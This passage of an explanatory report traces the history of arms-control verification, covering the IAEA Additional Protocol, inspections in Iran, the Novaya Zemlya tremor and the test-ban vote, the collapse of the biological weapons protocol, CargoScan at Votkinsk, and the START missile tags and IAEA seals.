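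| What the IAEA can conclude | That declared material is in peaceful use | Potentially also that the state has no undeclared material or activities |

The requirement to declare other buildings on nuclear sites would have applied to the part of Tuwaitha that inspectors had not visited. Iraq could still have lied about that part, but inspectors could have asked to see it.

The protocol was a compromise. According to Baker, early drafts by IAEA officials would have allowed sampling essentially anywhere in a country, for any purpose. Governments objected that this was too intrusive and might conflict with their constitutions. In the final text, a state that cannot provide access to a location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for instance at an adjacent location. Developing countries worried that the new measures would take money from technical assistance.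 Others feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the states with nuclear weapons volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants.

### Was this easier to repair than a faulty instrument?

In Iraq, most of the instruments had been in the wrong place, unlike in the dispute over Soviet yields, where the United States had monitored the right place but misread its instruments. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material, roughly enough for one bomb, from a facility under a standard agreement. That record may make inspections look more effective than they were, because a state has little reason to steal from a guarded store if it can build a secret plant instead. But critics could not easily claim that the measurements were worthless.

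This made the technical problem easier to fix. The IAEA could send the same inspectors to more places with much of the same equipment, and it did not have to settle a scientific dispute first. But environmental sampling was a real advance in instruments, and wider access would have been less useful without it, because inspectors who enter a suspicious building after its owners have emptied it may find only traces of nuclear material to measure.

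The political repair was harder than the technical one, because the IAEA needed each government's consent to see more of its territory, whereas seismologists could correct a biased formula without asking the Soviet Union. The protocol granting this access is voluntary, and most governments do not consider it an obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Secret programmes could therefore continue for years in countries with only the old agreement, such as Libya, Syria and Iran, which all built secret nuclear facilities. The IAEA did not conclude that one building in Syria had "very likely" been a reactor until several years after Israel bombed it.

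There is little evidence that the protocol would detect another secret programme like Iraq's. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or operate a secret plant for producing nuclear material while applying the protocol. The protocol may have deterred such attempts, or the states most likely to cheat may not have adopted it.

### Slow adoption

Australia signed an Additional Protocol in September 1997 and brought it into force that December. Others took much longer, as the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows. Armenia signed six days after Australia, but its protocol did not take effect until 2004. The board approved Algeria's in 2004, but Algeria signed it only in 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

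According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had additional protocols in force on 30 June 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, which would bring the total to about 146. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol in force at the end of 2024.

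Signing does not bring immediate reassurance either. Only 75 states have received the IAEA's broader conclusion that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the European Union, the agency was still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements.

The old gap may also reappear in new deals. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 that does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the arrangements under preparation came close to it, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). But inspectors could arrive at as little as two hours' notice only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, and faster access to declared sites would not have helped much in Iraq.

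### Iran's inspections in 2026

Iran at first refused the protocol, later applied it under the 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme, and stopped in 2021. That November the IAEA (2021) said that Iran's decision to abandon its commitments under the deal had seriously undermined monitoring.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By November 2025 the IAEA had inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit (IAEA, 2025). It stopped all field inspections in Iran in February 2026, when war broke out again, and resumed around the first week of June with a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Bushehr was also the only place it inspected in the quarter before its November board meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

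Since June 2025, the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's most sensitive material, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which inspectors would normally check every month. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, cites Grossi's estimate that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from this uranium if it decided to. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing started.

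Nobody blames the instruments for this. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Earlier in November, Iran had told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried that others might misuse information about its programme, after the United States offered up to $20 million for it. On 29 November, *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported that the head of Iran's nuclear organisation had ruled out inspections of attacked sites as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes.

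### Did the war drive the reform?

Iraq's defeat arguably did more to bring about reform than the inspectors' failure did. The inspectors had missed the programme for years, but this led to no reform because hardly anyone outside Iraq knew how much they had missed. The ceasefire terms gave them access to the secret sites, and the Security Council put pressure on Iraq when it obstructed them. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the IAEA might have kept visiting Tuwaitha twice a year until Iraq had a bomb.

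But the defeat gave inspectors special rights only in Iraq. The Additional Protocol needed the consent of governments that had neither lost a war nor been ordered by the Security Council to accept it. Baker, who uses the case to draw lessons for AI treaties, credits the reform to Iraq's near success. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations about the inspections of the 1990s, also gives formative roles to North Korea and South Africa, and neither case involved a military defeat. The war probably explains why the failure became known in such detail, but other countries changed their own inspections because of the failure itself.

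Iran's experience also suggests that military force does not bring access by itself. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged its three known operating enrichment plants, but inspectors can now see less than before. In October 2026 Grossi was still asking for access to Iran at a Security Council meeting, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports, even though Iran's safeguards agreement obliges it to let inspectors in. Iraq, by contrast, had to admit inspectors in 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire.

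## Did doubts about monitoring sink the test ban in 1999 and the biological weapons protocol in 2001?

The reforms that followed Iraq's secret programme went ahead because most governments were willing to let inspectors see more. Over the next few years the United States turned down two other agreements, both times citing weak verification as a reason. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, and in July 2001 the George W. Bush administration refused to support a protocol that would have added inspections to the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Opponents of the test ban could also cite a recent scare.

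### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, eleven months after the United States and Russia signed the test ban, seismometers picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, where Russia has its nuclear test site. Columbia University seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) report that a prototype of the treaty's data centre, in Virginia, automatically detected and located the tremor within about an hour.

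There were good reasons to be suspicious at first. As Ringdal (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, explains, the centre's initial analysis left open a location on land and found signals similar to those of an explosion. The network's nearest station, in northern Norway, happened to be out of action that day. The CIA also believed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. (Such experiments do not break the treaty if they cause no nuclear explosion.)

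Within days, seismologists had placed the tremor under the Kara Sea. But according to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, *The Washington Times* reported on 28 August that Pentagon officials had "high confidence" that Russia had tested a nuclear device of 100 to 1,000 tons. Spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake.

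Seismologists could check the location with a single station in Finland. P waves travel faster than S (shear) waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, which put the tremor roughly 80 kilometres farther from the station than that test. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* added records from a second station and located the tremor more than 100 kilometres south-east of the test site. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test under the seabed would have required a huge and conspicuous drilling operation. The tremor also had strong S waves for its size, as earthquakes do, and an aftershock followed four hours later.

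Nilsen (1997) reported that a classified US Air Force study had concluded by September that the event was most likely a small earthquake. Officials still called the event unresolved at the end of that month. On 4 November, after a review by outside experts, the CIA (1997) said that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. It added that the seismic data could not show for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

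This false alarm arose mainly from how officials evaluated the data and spoke about it in public. The instruments had little to do with it, because even without the nearest station, the network located the tremor well enough to show that a nuclear test was very unlikely. Richards and Kim complained that the Pentagon withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present the records at a research symposium on 25 September, two days after President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate.

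Richards and Kim argued that if seismologists could identify an event of magnitude 3.5 so easily, they could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3 or lower. That corresponds to an explosion of about 50 tons in close contact with the rock, or a few kilotons in a very large cavity. The CIA's experts thought the episode showed how hard it is to identify tests with very low yields. Both could be right, because the two groups had different sizes of explosion in mind.

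### From the tremor to the vote

Many people expected the tremor to feature in the Senate's debate, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thought it would probably play a key role. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American accusations were connected with ratification, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. Richards and Kim reported in October 1997 that some people were already using the tremor to argue that nobody could verify the treaty.

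But the Senate did not debate the treaty for another two years. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements that Helms wanted to defeat, one on missile defence and one on climate change. By the time of the vote, the tremor seems to have mattered little. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition campaigning for the treaty, does not mention the tremor when he discusses the arguments over verification in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*.

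The broader worry about small tests remained. Paul Robinson had led the American negotiators at the time of the 1988 joint experiment and now directed the Sandia weapons laboratory. He testified on 7 October 1999 that tests below one kiloton could be useful for some weapon designs, and that monitoring was very unlikely ever to identify all such tests. Kimball replied that tests below a few hundred tons could not show whether a hydrogen bomb would work properly, so a country that cheated would gain little from them.

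Kimball's answer is right about hydrogen bombs but leaves out simpler weapons. According to a 2012 National Academies study, summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), tests below 100 tons could help a state check the safety of its weapons and develop small fission bombs. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could also help it improve how a bomb compresses its nuclear fuel. A treaty that bans every nuclear explosion will always ban some that are too small to detect, however good the network is, so senators had to decide whether those tests mattered.

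This gap was real and opponents described it correctly, which is the best argument that monitoring sank the treaty. But the timing counts against that explanation. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one. The Republican senator Jon Kyl said that opponents had 34 votes by 14 September, more than three weeks before Robinson testified. Kyl and James Schlesinger, the former defence secretary who had insisted on the 150-kiloton limit in 1974, had been lobbying undecided Republicans for weeks before the White House began a serious campaign in early October.

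On 12 October, 62 of the 100 senators asked their leaders to postpone a decision until the next Congress. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reports that one of them, John Warner, opposed the treaty but feared the message that rejecting it would send to other countries. Postponing the vote required unanimous consent, and five Republicans reportedly told their leader that they would block it. One of the five, Bob Smith, said a delay would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty: "There is no conservative victory in that." The next day the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, largely along party lines. A commentator for the Arms Control Association thought the final weeks of debate had been "at least three parts politics for every one part substance".

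Much of the substantive debate concerned American weapons rather than foreign ones. Opponents said that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to fix problems. Kimball cites a later study in which the weapons laboratories found that nuclear tests had revealed less than 1 per cent of some 830 defects. The laboratory directors said they could maintain the arsenal without testing if Congress fully funded their research programme, but they did not expect to complete that programme until the middle of the next decade. A senator who worried about maintaining the arsenal without tests had reason to reject even a perfectly verifiable treaty.

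Supporters did not claim that verification would be perfect. In the Congressional Record, one senator who favoured the treaty called its verification "reasonably effective" and argued that the United States would be better off with the treaty "on a balance of risks". Doubts about detecting small tests gave opponents a respectable argument and may have turned a few moderates against the treaty. But these doubts probably did not decide the outcome, since opponents had enough votes before the hearings and many had objections that could not have been resolved by better seismology.

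### The network kept growing

Opponents of the treaty also tried in Congress to cut the American contribution to its monitoring network, but failed in 1998 and 1999. The United States was paying about a quarter of the treaty organisation's budget, which rose from $74.7 million in 1999 to $79.9 million in 2000. Ralph Alewine, who ran the Defense Department's nuclear treaty programme, liked the arrangement because it gave the United States data it could not get any other way. The network was useful to the country whether or not the treaty took effect, which probably protected its funding.

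The organisation had planned to finish building the network in 2001, but by February 2026 it had certified 307 of 337 facilities. Some record seismic waves, others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and still others collect radioactive particles and gases.

Baker found no known major failure in the network's record, which includes detecting all six North Korean tests from 2006 to 2017. This is good evidence that the network works for explosions of ordinary size, but weaker evidence that it would catch cheating. North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to know about them, and nobody can count any secret tests that the network missed.

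The organisation has sometimes promised too much. In October 2025 its head said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Just over three months later, he gave a detection threshold of about 500 tons (Floyd 2026).

The network can detect explosions below that general threshold at some places. Liang cites two experts at the Livermore laboratory who wrote in 2020 that it might detect explosions of a few tons or less at a known test site, where analysts can compare new signals with records of old tests. But showing what caused a signal is harder than detecting it.

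### Two faint signals near Lop Nur

Floyd had issued the October statement on the day President Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made the more specific charge that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden its tests by decoupling. This technique, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, had troubled the test ban negotiators in 1959.

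Floyd replied the same day that the network had not detected any event that looked like a nuclear test on that date. China's ambassador in Vienna used this statement to dispute the charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February, another American official gave the exact time, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd now said that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below its threshold, and the data alone could not show what had caused them.

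Floyd's two statements are consistent, but many readers would have taken the first to mean that nothing had happened. A network that can reliably identify only explosions above 500 tons cannot rule out that a country tested a smaller or muffled one.

The seismic evidence remains thin. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they usually are in an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and small earthquakes can look similar. NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that he could not confirm or deny a test. The 1997 tremor was easier to judge because its ground motion was more than five times as strong and its location alone almost ruled out a test.

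Decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, makes it harder to set an upper limit on the size of the alleged test. The strongest muffling on record, by a factor of 70, was in salt, and the National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. At those factors, the seismic signal from a 400-ton explosion would look like that of a 10- to 20-ton one. The testers would also have to predict how much the cavity would muffle the explosion and keep radioactive gas from leaking through cracks in the rock.

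The charge prompted Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, to re-examine the network's records for three days around the alleged test. The usual method looks for a sudden rise in signal strength. Kitov instead searched for wave patterns that matched those of 76 earlier events in the region, a method that can detect signals about ten times weaker. The official bulletin listed one event in the area on 22 June and none on the days around it. Kitov's automatic search produced 30 events, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining, and analysts would still have to confirm that the events were real. The more sensitive method therefore left more events to explain, a problem that had already appeared with the Geneva network of 1958.

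Outside experts have not dismissed the charge. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, calls the seismic evidence inconclusive but says Berlin should seriously consider the possibility that China broke the ban. The United States may also have unpublished intelligence, but the official who had released the magnitude declined to tell NPR whether it does.

On-site inspectors might be able to settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary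 measures at their test sites until the treaty enters into force. He says that some governments called a similar idea premature in 2005.

Washington responded in September 2026 by setting off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). It has also held quiet talks with China about China's arsenal amid doubts that China is complying with the ban, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). But Trump has used the alleged tests as a reason to threaten new American ones. The same uncertain signals have led to research to improve monitoring and put the test moratorium at risk.

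### Why laboratories are harder to check

A breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is harder to recognize than a breach of the test ban. The convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a breach depends partly on why someone has them. A vaccine maker and a weapons maker can use the same equipment. The convention also has no formal system for checking compliance.

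Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation to the protocol talks until early 2001, explains in *The BWC Protocol* how small a weapons programme could be. A few kilograms of a biological agent could kill thousands of people, and the equipment to make it might fit in one room. A state would not need a stockpile, because it could take over an ordinary factory and grow large quantities from starter cultures within days.

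Chemical weapons are easier to monitor than biological ones. Their ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so they have to be made in recognisable plants, and economics limits the number of those plants. Inspectors can list them all and visit them regularly, and any plant missing from the list is suspicious for that reason alone. The United States estimated that it had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant biological sites, and the list kept changing.

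### An expert study and some practice visits

The convention's worst known failure helped start the talks on inspections. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to illegal biological weapons work in Sverdlovsk, where anthrax had broken out near a secret Soviet facility in 1979. Inspectors also uncovered Iraq's biological programme after the Gulf War. According to Ward, these revelations and the conclusion of a treaty banning chemical weapons increased international support for strengthening the convention.

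The United States believed from the beginning that an international system could not verify the convention, so in 1991 it blocked negotiations and accepted only a technical study. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts, known as VEREX, examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to taking samples inside buildings. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could increase confidence in compliance. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", but they gave supporters of inspections enough grounds to ask for negotiations in 1994.

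A more ambitious trial was under way at the same time. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's biological facilities. American and British teams visited civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the other two countries, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits ended in the mid-1990s because the governments could not agree on access to military laboratories, which the American and British teams most wanted to see. The breakdown showed that a state could open less sensitive sites while keeping the important ones closed.

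Several countries, including Britain and Canada, also held trial inspections at their own factories and research institutes. British officials concluded that companies could protect their trade secrets by controlling what inspectors saw, which weakened one of industry's main objections. But the hosts were cooperative and had no weapons programme to hide, so the trials could not show whether inspectors would detect cheating.

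### The American refusal

By March 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the chairman of the protocol talks, Tibor Toth, had produced a compromise draft. It would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to some of them, and allowed them to ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the draft and said no changes could make it acceptable. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) gives the text of his statement.

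Mahley's main technical argument was that states would declare only a small and almost random part of the sites that could make biological weapons, and inspectors would visit only a random part of those. If states declared a tenth of the relevant sites, for example, and inspectors visited a tenth of the declared ones each year, the average site would have a 1-in-100 chance of a visit each year. A secret laboratory would never be visited, because it would not be declared. Most visits would also take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, and these countries were the least likely to cheat.

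He also argued that more intrusive inspections would not solve the problem. American officials had considered the most extensive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce accurate or complete information. Such inspections would also expose more secrets. A factory's capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could reveal how it kept costs down. The United States also had the largest declared biological defence programme and feared that inspections would expose its weak points.

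The sampling objection is strong against routine visits but applies differently to investigations of suspected sites. Inspectors could have used such investigations to follow up a tip from an intelligence agency, much as the IAEA does with undeclared nuclear sites. They would still have had to find evidence before the suspects cleaned up or claimed a peaceful purpose. James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the original convention, told Congress that an imperfect protocol would still make the United States safer (Mahley, 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

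### Was monitoring the real objection?

Doubts about monitoring mattered more in the protocol decision than in the test ban vote. The United States had expressed them for ten years, and they applied to the protocol's whole design. But they don't explain the decision alone. According to Ward, the Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify the convention, but still decided to negotiate because it thought more openness would deter some violations. The Clinton and Bush administrations therefore held similar technical views but disagreed about whether a weak system was worth having.

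Industry secrecy made the doubts harder to overcome, because the draft protocol seemed to offer little detection while posing a significant risk to companies. The United States might have accepted some risk to its companies, as it did under the chemical weapons treaty, if inspections had been likely to catch cheats. It might also have accepted a weak system if companies had had nothing to lose.

Some governments also made demands that had nothing to do with detection, so even a perfect way to detect biological weapons would not have removed them. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led a campaign to limit national export controls on biological equipment. Russia wanted the protocol to define permitted quantities of germs, which Ward suspects would have protected illegal work. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.

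Ward concludes that the talks would have failed even without the American refusal. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others had called for a return to the older draft, with its hundreds of unresolved passages, and every decision needed consensus. But Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that, in the two days before Mahley spoke, speakers for more than 50 of about 55 participating states supported Toth's text as the basis for a decision. Ward may still be right, because a government can support a text as a basis and block it at the end. The American refusal ended the talks before anyone could find out, and it spared the other opponents the blame.

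The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 based on a prediction about how well monitoring would work. Nobody had built the monitoring system, so it had not failed, and no later experience with inspections could correct the prediction.

### After the collapse

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating process. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that the proposal caused such an uproar that the convention's members suspended their review conference on its last day. They met again in 2002 and settled for yearly discussions of less divisive subjects, such as national laws and disease surveillance. In 2006 they created a three-person support office.

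The convention still has no inspectors, but verification returned to the formal agenda in December 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In December 2024 the group failed to agree on a package of measures. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using a verification system based on AI.

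## What became of monitoring devices installed on the other side's territory?

The talks on biological weapons collapsed before anyone had built an inspection system, but the missile treaties of the late Cold War let each side install equipment on the other's territory. Inspectors fear that their hosts will tamper with such equipment, because the hosts control the building, the power supply and whatever happens when the inspectors are away. The hosts, in turn, worry that it will collect more than it is supposed to.

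Johnston and Maerli (2003) point out in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that ordinary security is easier than treaty monitoring. A company that installs an alarm owns both the building and the goods inside, and a thief has to break in. Under an arms treaty, the suspect is the host country, which owns the building and the goods, employs the staff, and can assign a million to a billion times more people and money to defeating the alarm than a small gang could. The host can also insist on understanding and approving any hardware before it comes in, so the inspectors can't rely on keeping its workings secret.

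### An X-ray machine at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. It still allowed the factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, to make the longer-range SS-25. Missiles left the factory in closed canisters inside railcars, so the Soviet Union could in principle have sent out an SS-20 disguised as an SS-25. To prevent this, 30 Americans lived at the gate and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

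The Americans also brought CargoScan, a large X-ray machine, to see inside the canisters. It could measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while a cable pulled the railcar through. Soviet officials worried that the X-rays might affect the solid fuel and reveal design details.

CargoScan was the only part of the treaty's monitoring to run late. In June 1989, a year after the first inspectors arrived, Soviet officials had not yet approved the technical documents and their engineers had not finished the building. The two governments did not settle the operating procedures until December. The Americans declared the machine ready in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed and raised questions about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of data on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls that the treaty's opponents in Washington were by then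 using the delay as proof that nobody could verify peace (*The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, The Moscow Times, 2015). One of them was Senator Jesse Helms, who later held up the test ban treaty.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep it under watch in a nearby inspection building while their governments talked. The factory faced fines for late delivery, and its managers asked the Americans, half-jokingly, to help pay the $27,000 it already owed. On 9 March the managers announced that the missile was leaving. The American commander used a treaty right to have the canister opened, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which matched the SS-25 rather than the two-stage SS-20. That missile left without a scan, as did two more that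 day that the inspectors had checked only by hand.

The US secretary of state formally protested, and experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory. They changed some procedures to meet the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the treaty. By the end of March it was scanning missiles. According to The Moscow Times, the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

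The dispute was about whether the host had accepted CargoScan, which had not given a wrong reading. Two things probably made it easier to settle. Inspectors could still open a canister, so they had some way to check while the two sides argued. Both governments were also negotiating a treaty on long-range missiles, and their negotiators were watching how the INF inspections went. Americans stayed outside the factory for about two decades and left in December 2009, when the treaty on long-range missiles expired. Its successor, New START, did not restore the permanent posts.

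A much simpler device, a neutron counter, caused less trouble. Some former SS-20 bases now housed SS-25s, and inspectors had to check that no SS-20s remained there. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by counting the neutrons that came through the canister. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history of the INF inspections, explains that an American team first took benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed on the spot, and that inspectors compared all later readings with these. A neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design, and the host could watch the whole measurement.

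Radiation detectors remained in use under New START, but they depended on government support. Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) says the treaty needed fewer than 24 sets, too few for a private company to make a profit.

### Missiles with number plates

The INF Treaty eliminated all the missiles it covered, but the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 only reduced the number of long-range missiles. An inspector who found a missile therefore had to know whether it was one the treaty allowed. Number plates solve the same problem for cars, which officials could otherwise count only by gathering them all in one place at the same time. If every legal missile had a tag that nobody could copy or move, a single untagged missile would be evidence of cheating.

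In the mid-1980s the US Energy Department asked Sandia to develop a tag for rocket motors. Sandia's reflective particle tag was a patch of clear plastic containing flakes of a shiny mineral. A reading device lit the patch from 20 angles and photographed the reflections from each. Because the flakes settled at random, nobody could easily make a second patch with the same reflections.

The Livermore laboratory, working quietly for the US military's Joint Staff, defeated the first version in 1988 or 1989. American negotiators were demonstrating the system to the Soviet delegation around the same time, according to Hill and colleagues (1994) in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency. The failure led to more research, and Fuller (2006), a former manager of the work, says in the personal account *US START TID Development Program* that embarrassment over the defeat was probably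 one reason money became plentiful. Seven laboratories took part, and when one developed a tag, another tried to defeat it. They assumed a cheater would have an unlimited budget and no inspectors nearby, and they ruled out hidden features.

Several ideas failed for ordinary engineering reasons, as Hill and colleagues found:

| Device | What makes each one unique | Problem in testing | What happened to it |
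|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective particle tag | Random reflections from mineral flakes | Livermore defeated the first version | Sandia improved it, and the agency archived working prototypes |
| Ultrasonic tag | Random structure inside the missile's own casing | It too often failed to recognise a genuine match | Its developers recommended archiving it |
| Fibre-optic seal | Light leaking between randomly aligned glass fibres | The prototype's connectors and scanner caused difficulties | The Energy Department said in June 1991 that it was not ready |
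| Diode tag | The pattern in which a group of diodes re-emits microwaves | The pattern changed with temperature | The agency returned it to the laboratory |

The ultrasonic tag's errors would have been serious under a treaty, because they would have made an honest country's missile look like an illegal substitute. Fuller is more positive about the tag, saying the government's review group accepted both it and the improved particle tag in 1991 or 1992, and that the Defense Department prepared both for use.

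By then the government had spent $30 million over six years, but inspectors never used either tag under START. The treaty, signed in July 1991, relied instead on unique identifiers that each country made and attached to its own missiles, and the other side could only read them. This was a much weaker check, because a country could put the same number on two missiles and an inspector who saw only one of them would not notice.

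Fuller did not know exactly why the government gave up the high-technology tags. He thought that one or both countries might have found them too complicated or intrusive, or that the reason might have been political convenience. The defeat of the first tag is a poor explanation, because Sandia had fixed the weakness. Cost doesn't explain it well either, since most of the development money had already been spent. Testing continued after the signing, and the newest version proved better than the original in a second trial in April 1992.

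Sandia also worked on a "buddy tag" that did not touch the missile, which removed the worry about attaching foreign equipment to a weapon. The host would keep one tag for each missile and, when inspectors arrived at short notice, would have to produce as many tags as missiles. Motion sensors would reveal whether someone had brought a tag to the site in the previous day or two, so the host could not use a tag from elsewhere to account for an extra missile. Researchers later built a new prototype, but the buddy tag has remained a research project.

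Other START research was also used outside the treaty. One of Sandia's fibre-optic seals led to the Cobra seal, and the IAEA has used about 1,200 Cobra seals a year. Sandia has also continued to develop reflective particle tags for safeguards and future treaties.

### How the IAEA changed its seals

Unlike a tag, a seal must also show whether someone has opened a container. It needs its own identity, or a cheat could cut it off, open the container and fit a copy.

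Since the 1960s the IAEA's main seal has been a loop of wire that closes inside a small copper and brass cup with unique marks on its inner surface. An inspector checks the wire, cuts off the seal and takes it to headquarters in Vienna for further examination. The design came from American domestic security, and Johnston and Maerli say the IAEA made only very minor changes to it. They thought the seals in use in 2003 did not generally offer the high security needed against cheating by a state. They were particularly worried that inspectors left their own equipment and calibration standards in the host's building, often protected only by such seals.

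The IAEA kept using seals but made its testing stricter. It will not use a new seal until specialists have looked for ways to defeat it. If they find a serious weakness only after the design is complete, the IAEA may lose years of work. In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested that these specialists work with the designers from the start. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) reports that this approach produced an improved adhesive seal, VOID-3, but makes development slower and more expensive.

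The metal seal lasted much longer. After more than 50 years, IAEA staff were still working on a successor. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes how hard it was to replace such a familiar seal while balancing cost, security and ease of use. In 2022 the IAEA demonstrated a coin-sized seal of aluminium and polycarbonate, with etched patterns that are meant to be impossible to copy unnoticed. It needs no battery, and an inspector can check it on site with a handheld reader. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals.

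Security was only one reason for the change. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, so it also had a lot to gain from no longer sending them to Vienna. It had permanent legal authority and a steady need for seals, so it could improve them slowly, while the START tags had to be acceptable to both governments by the time they finished the treaty.

### Recognising a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear warheads are harder to verify than missiles or containers, because the measurements that would identify a warhead also reveal how it works. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at energies that depend on its isotopes, and its neutrons help show how much of it there is. An expert with a full set of readings could learn a good deal about the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so they cannot let international inspectors see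 such data.

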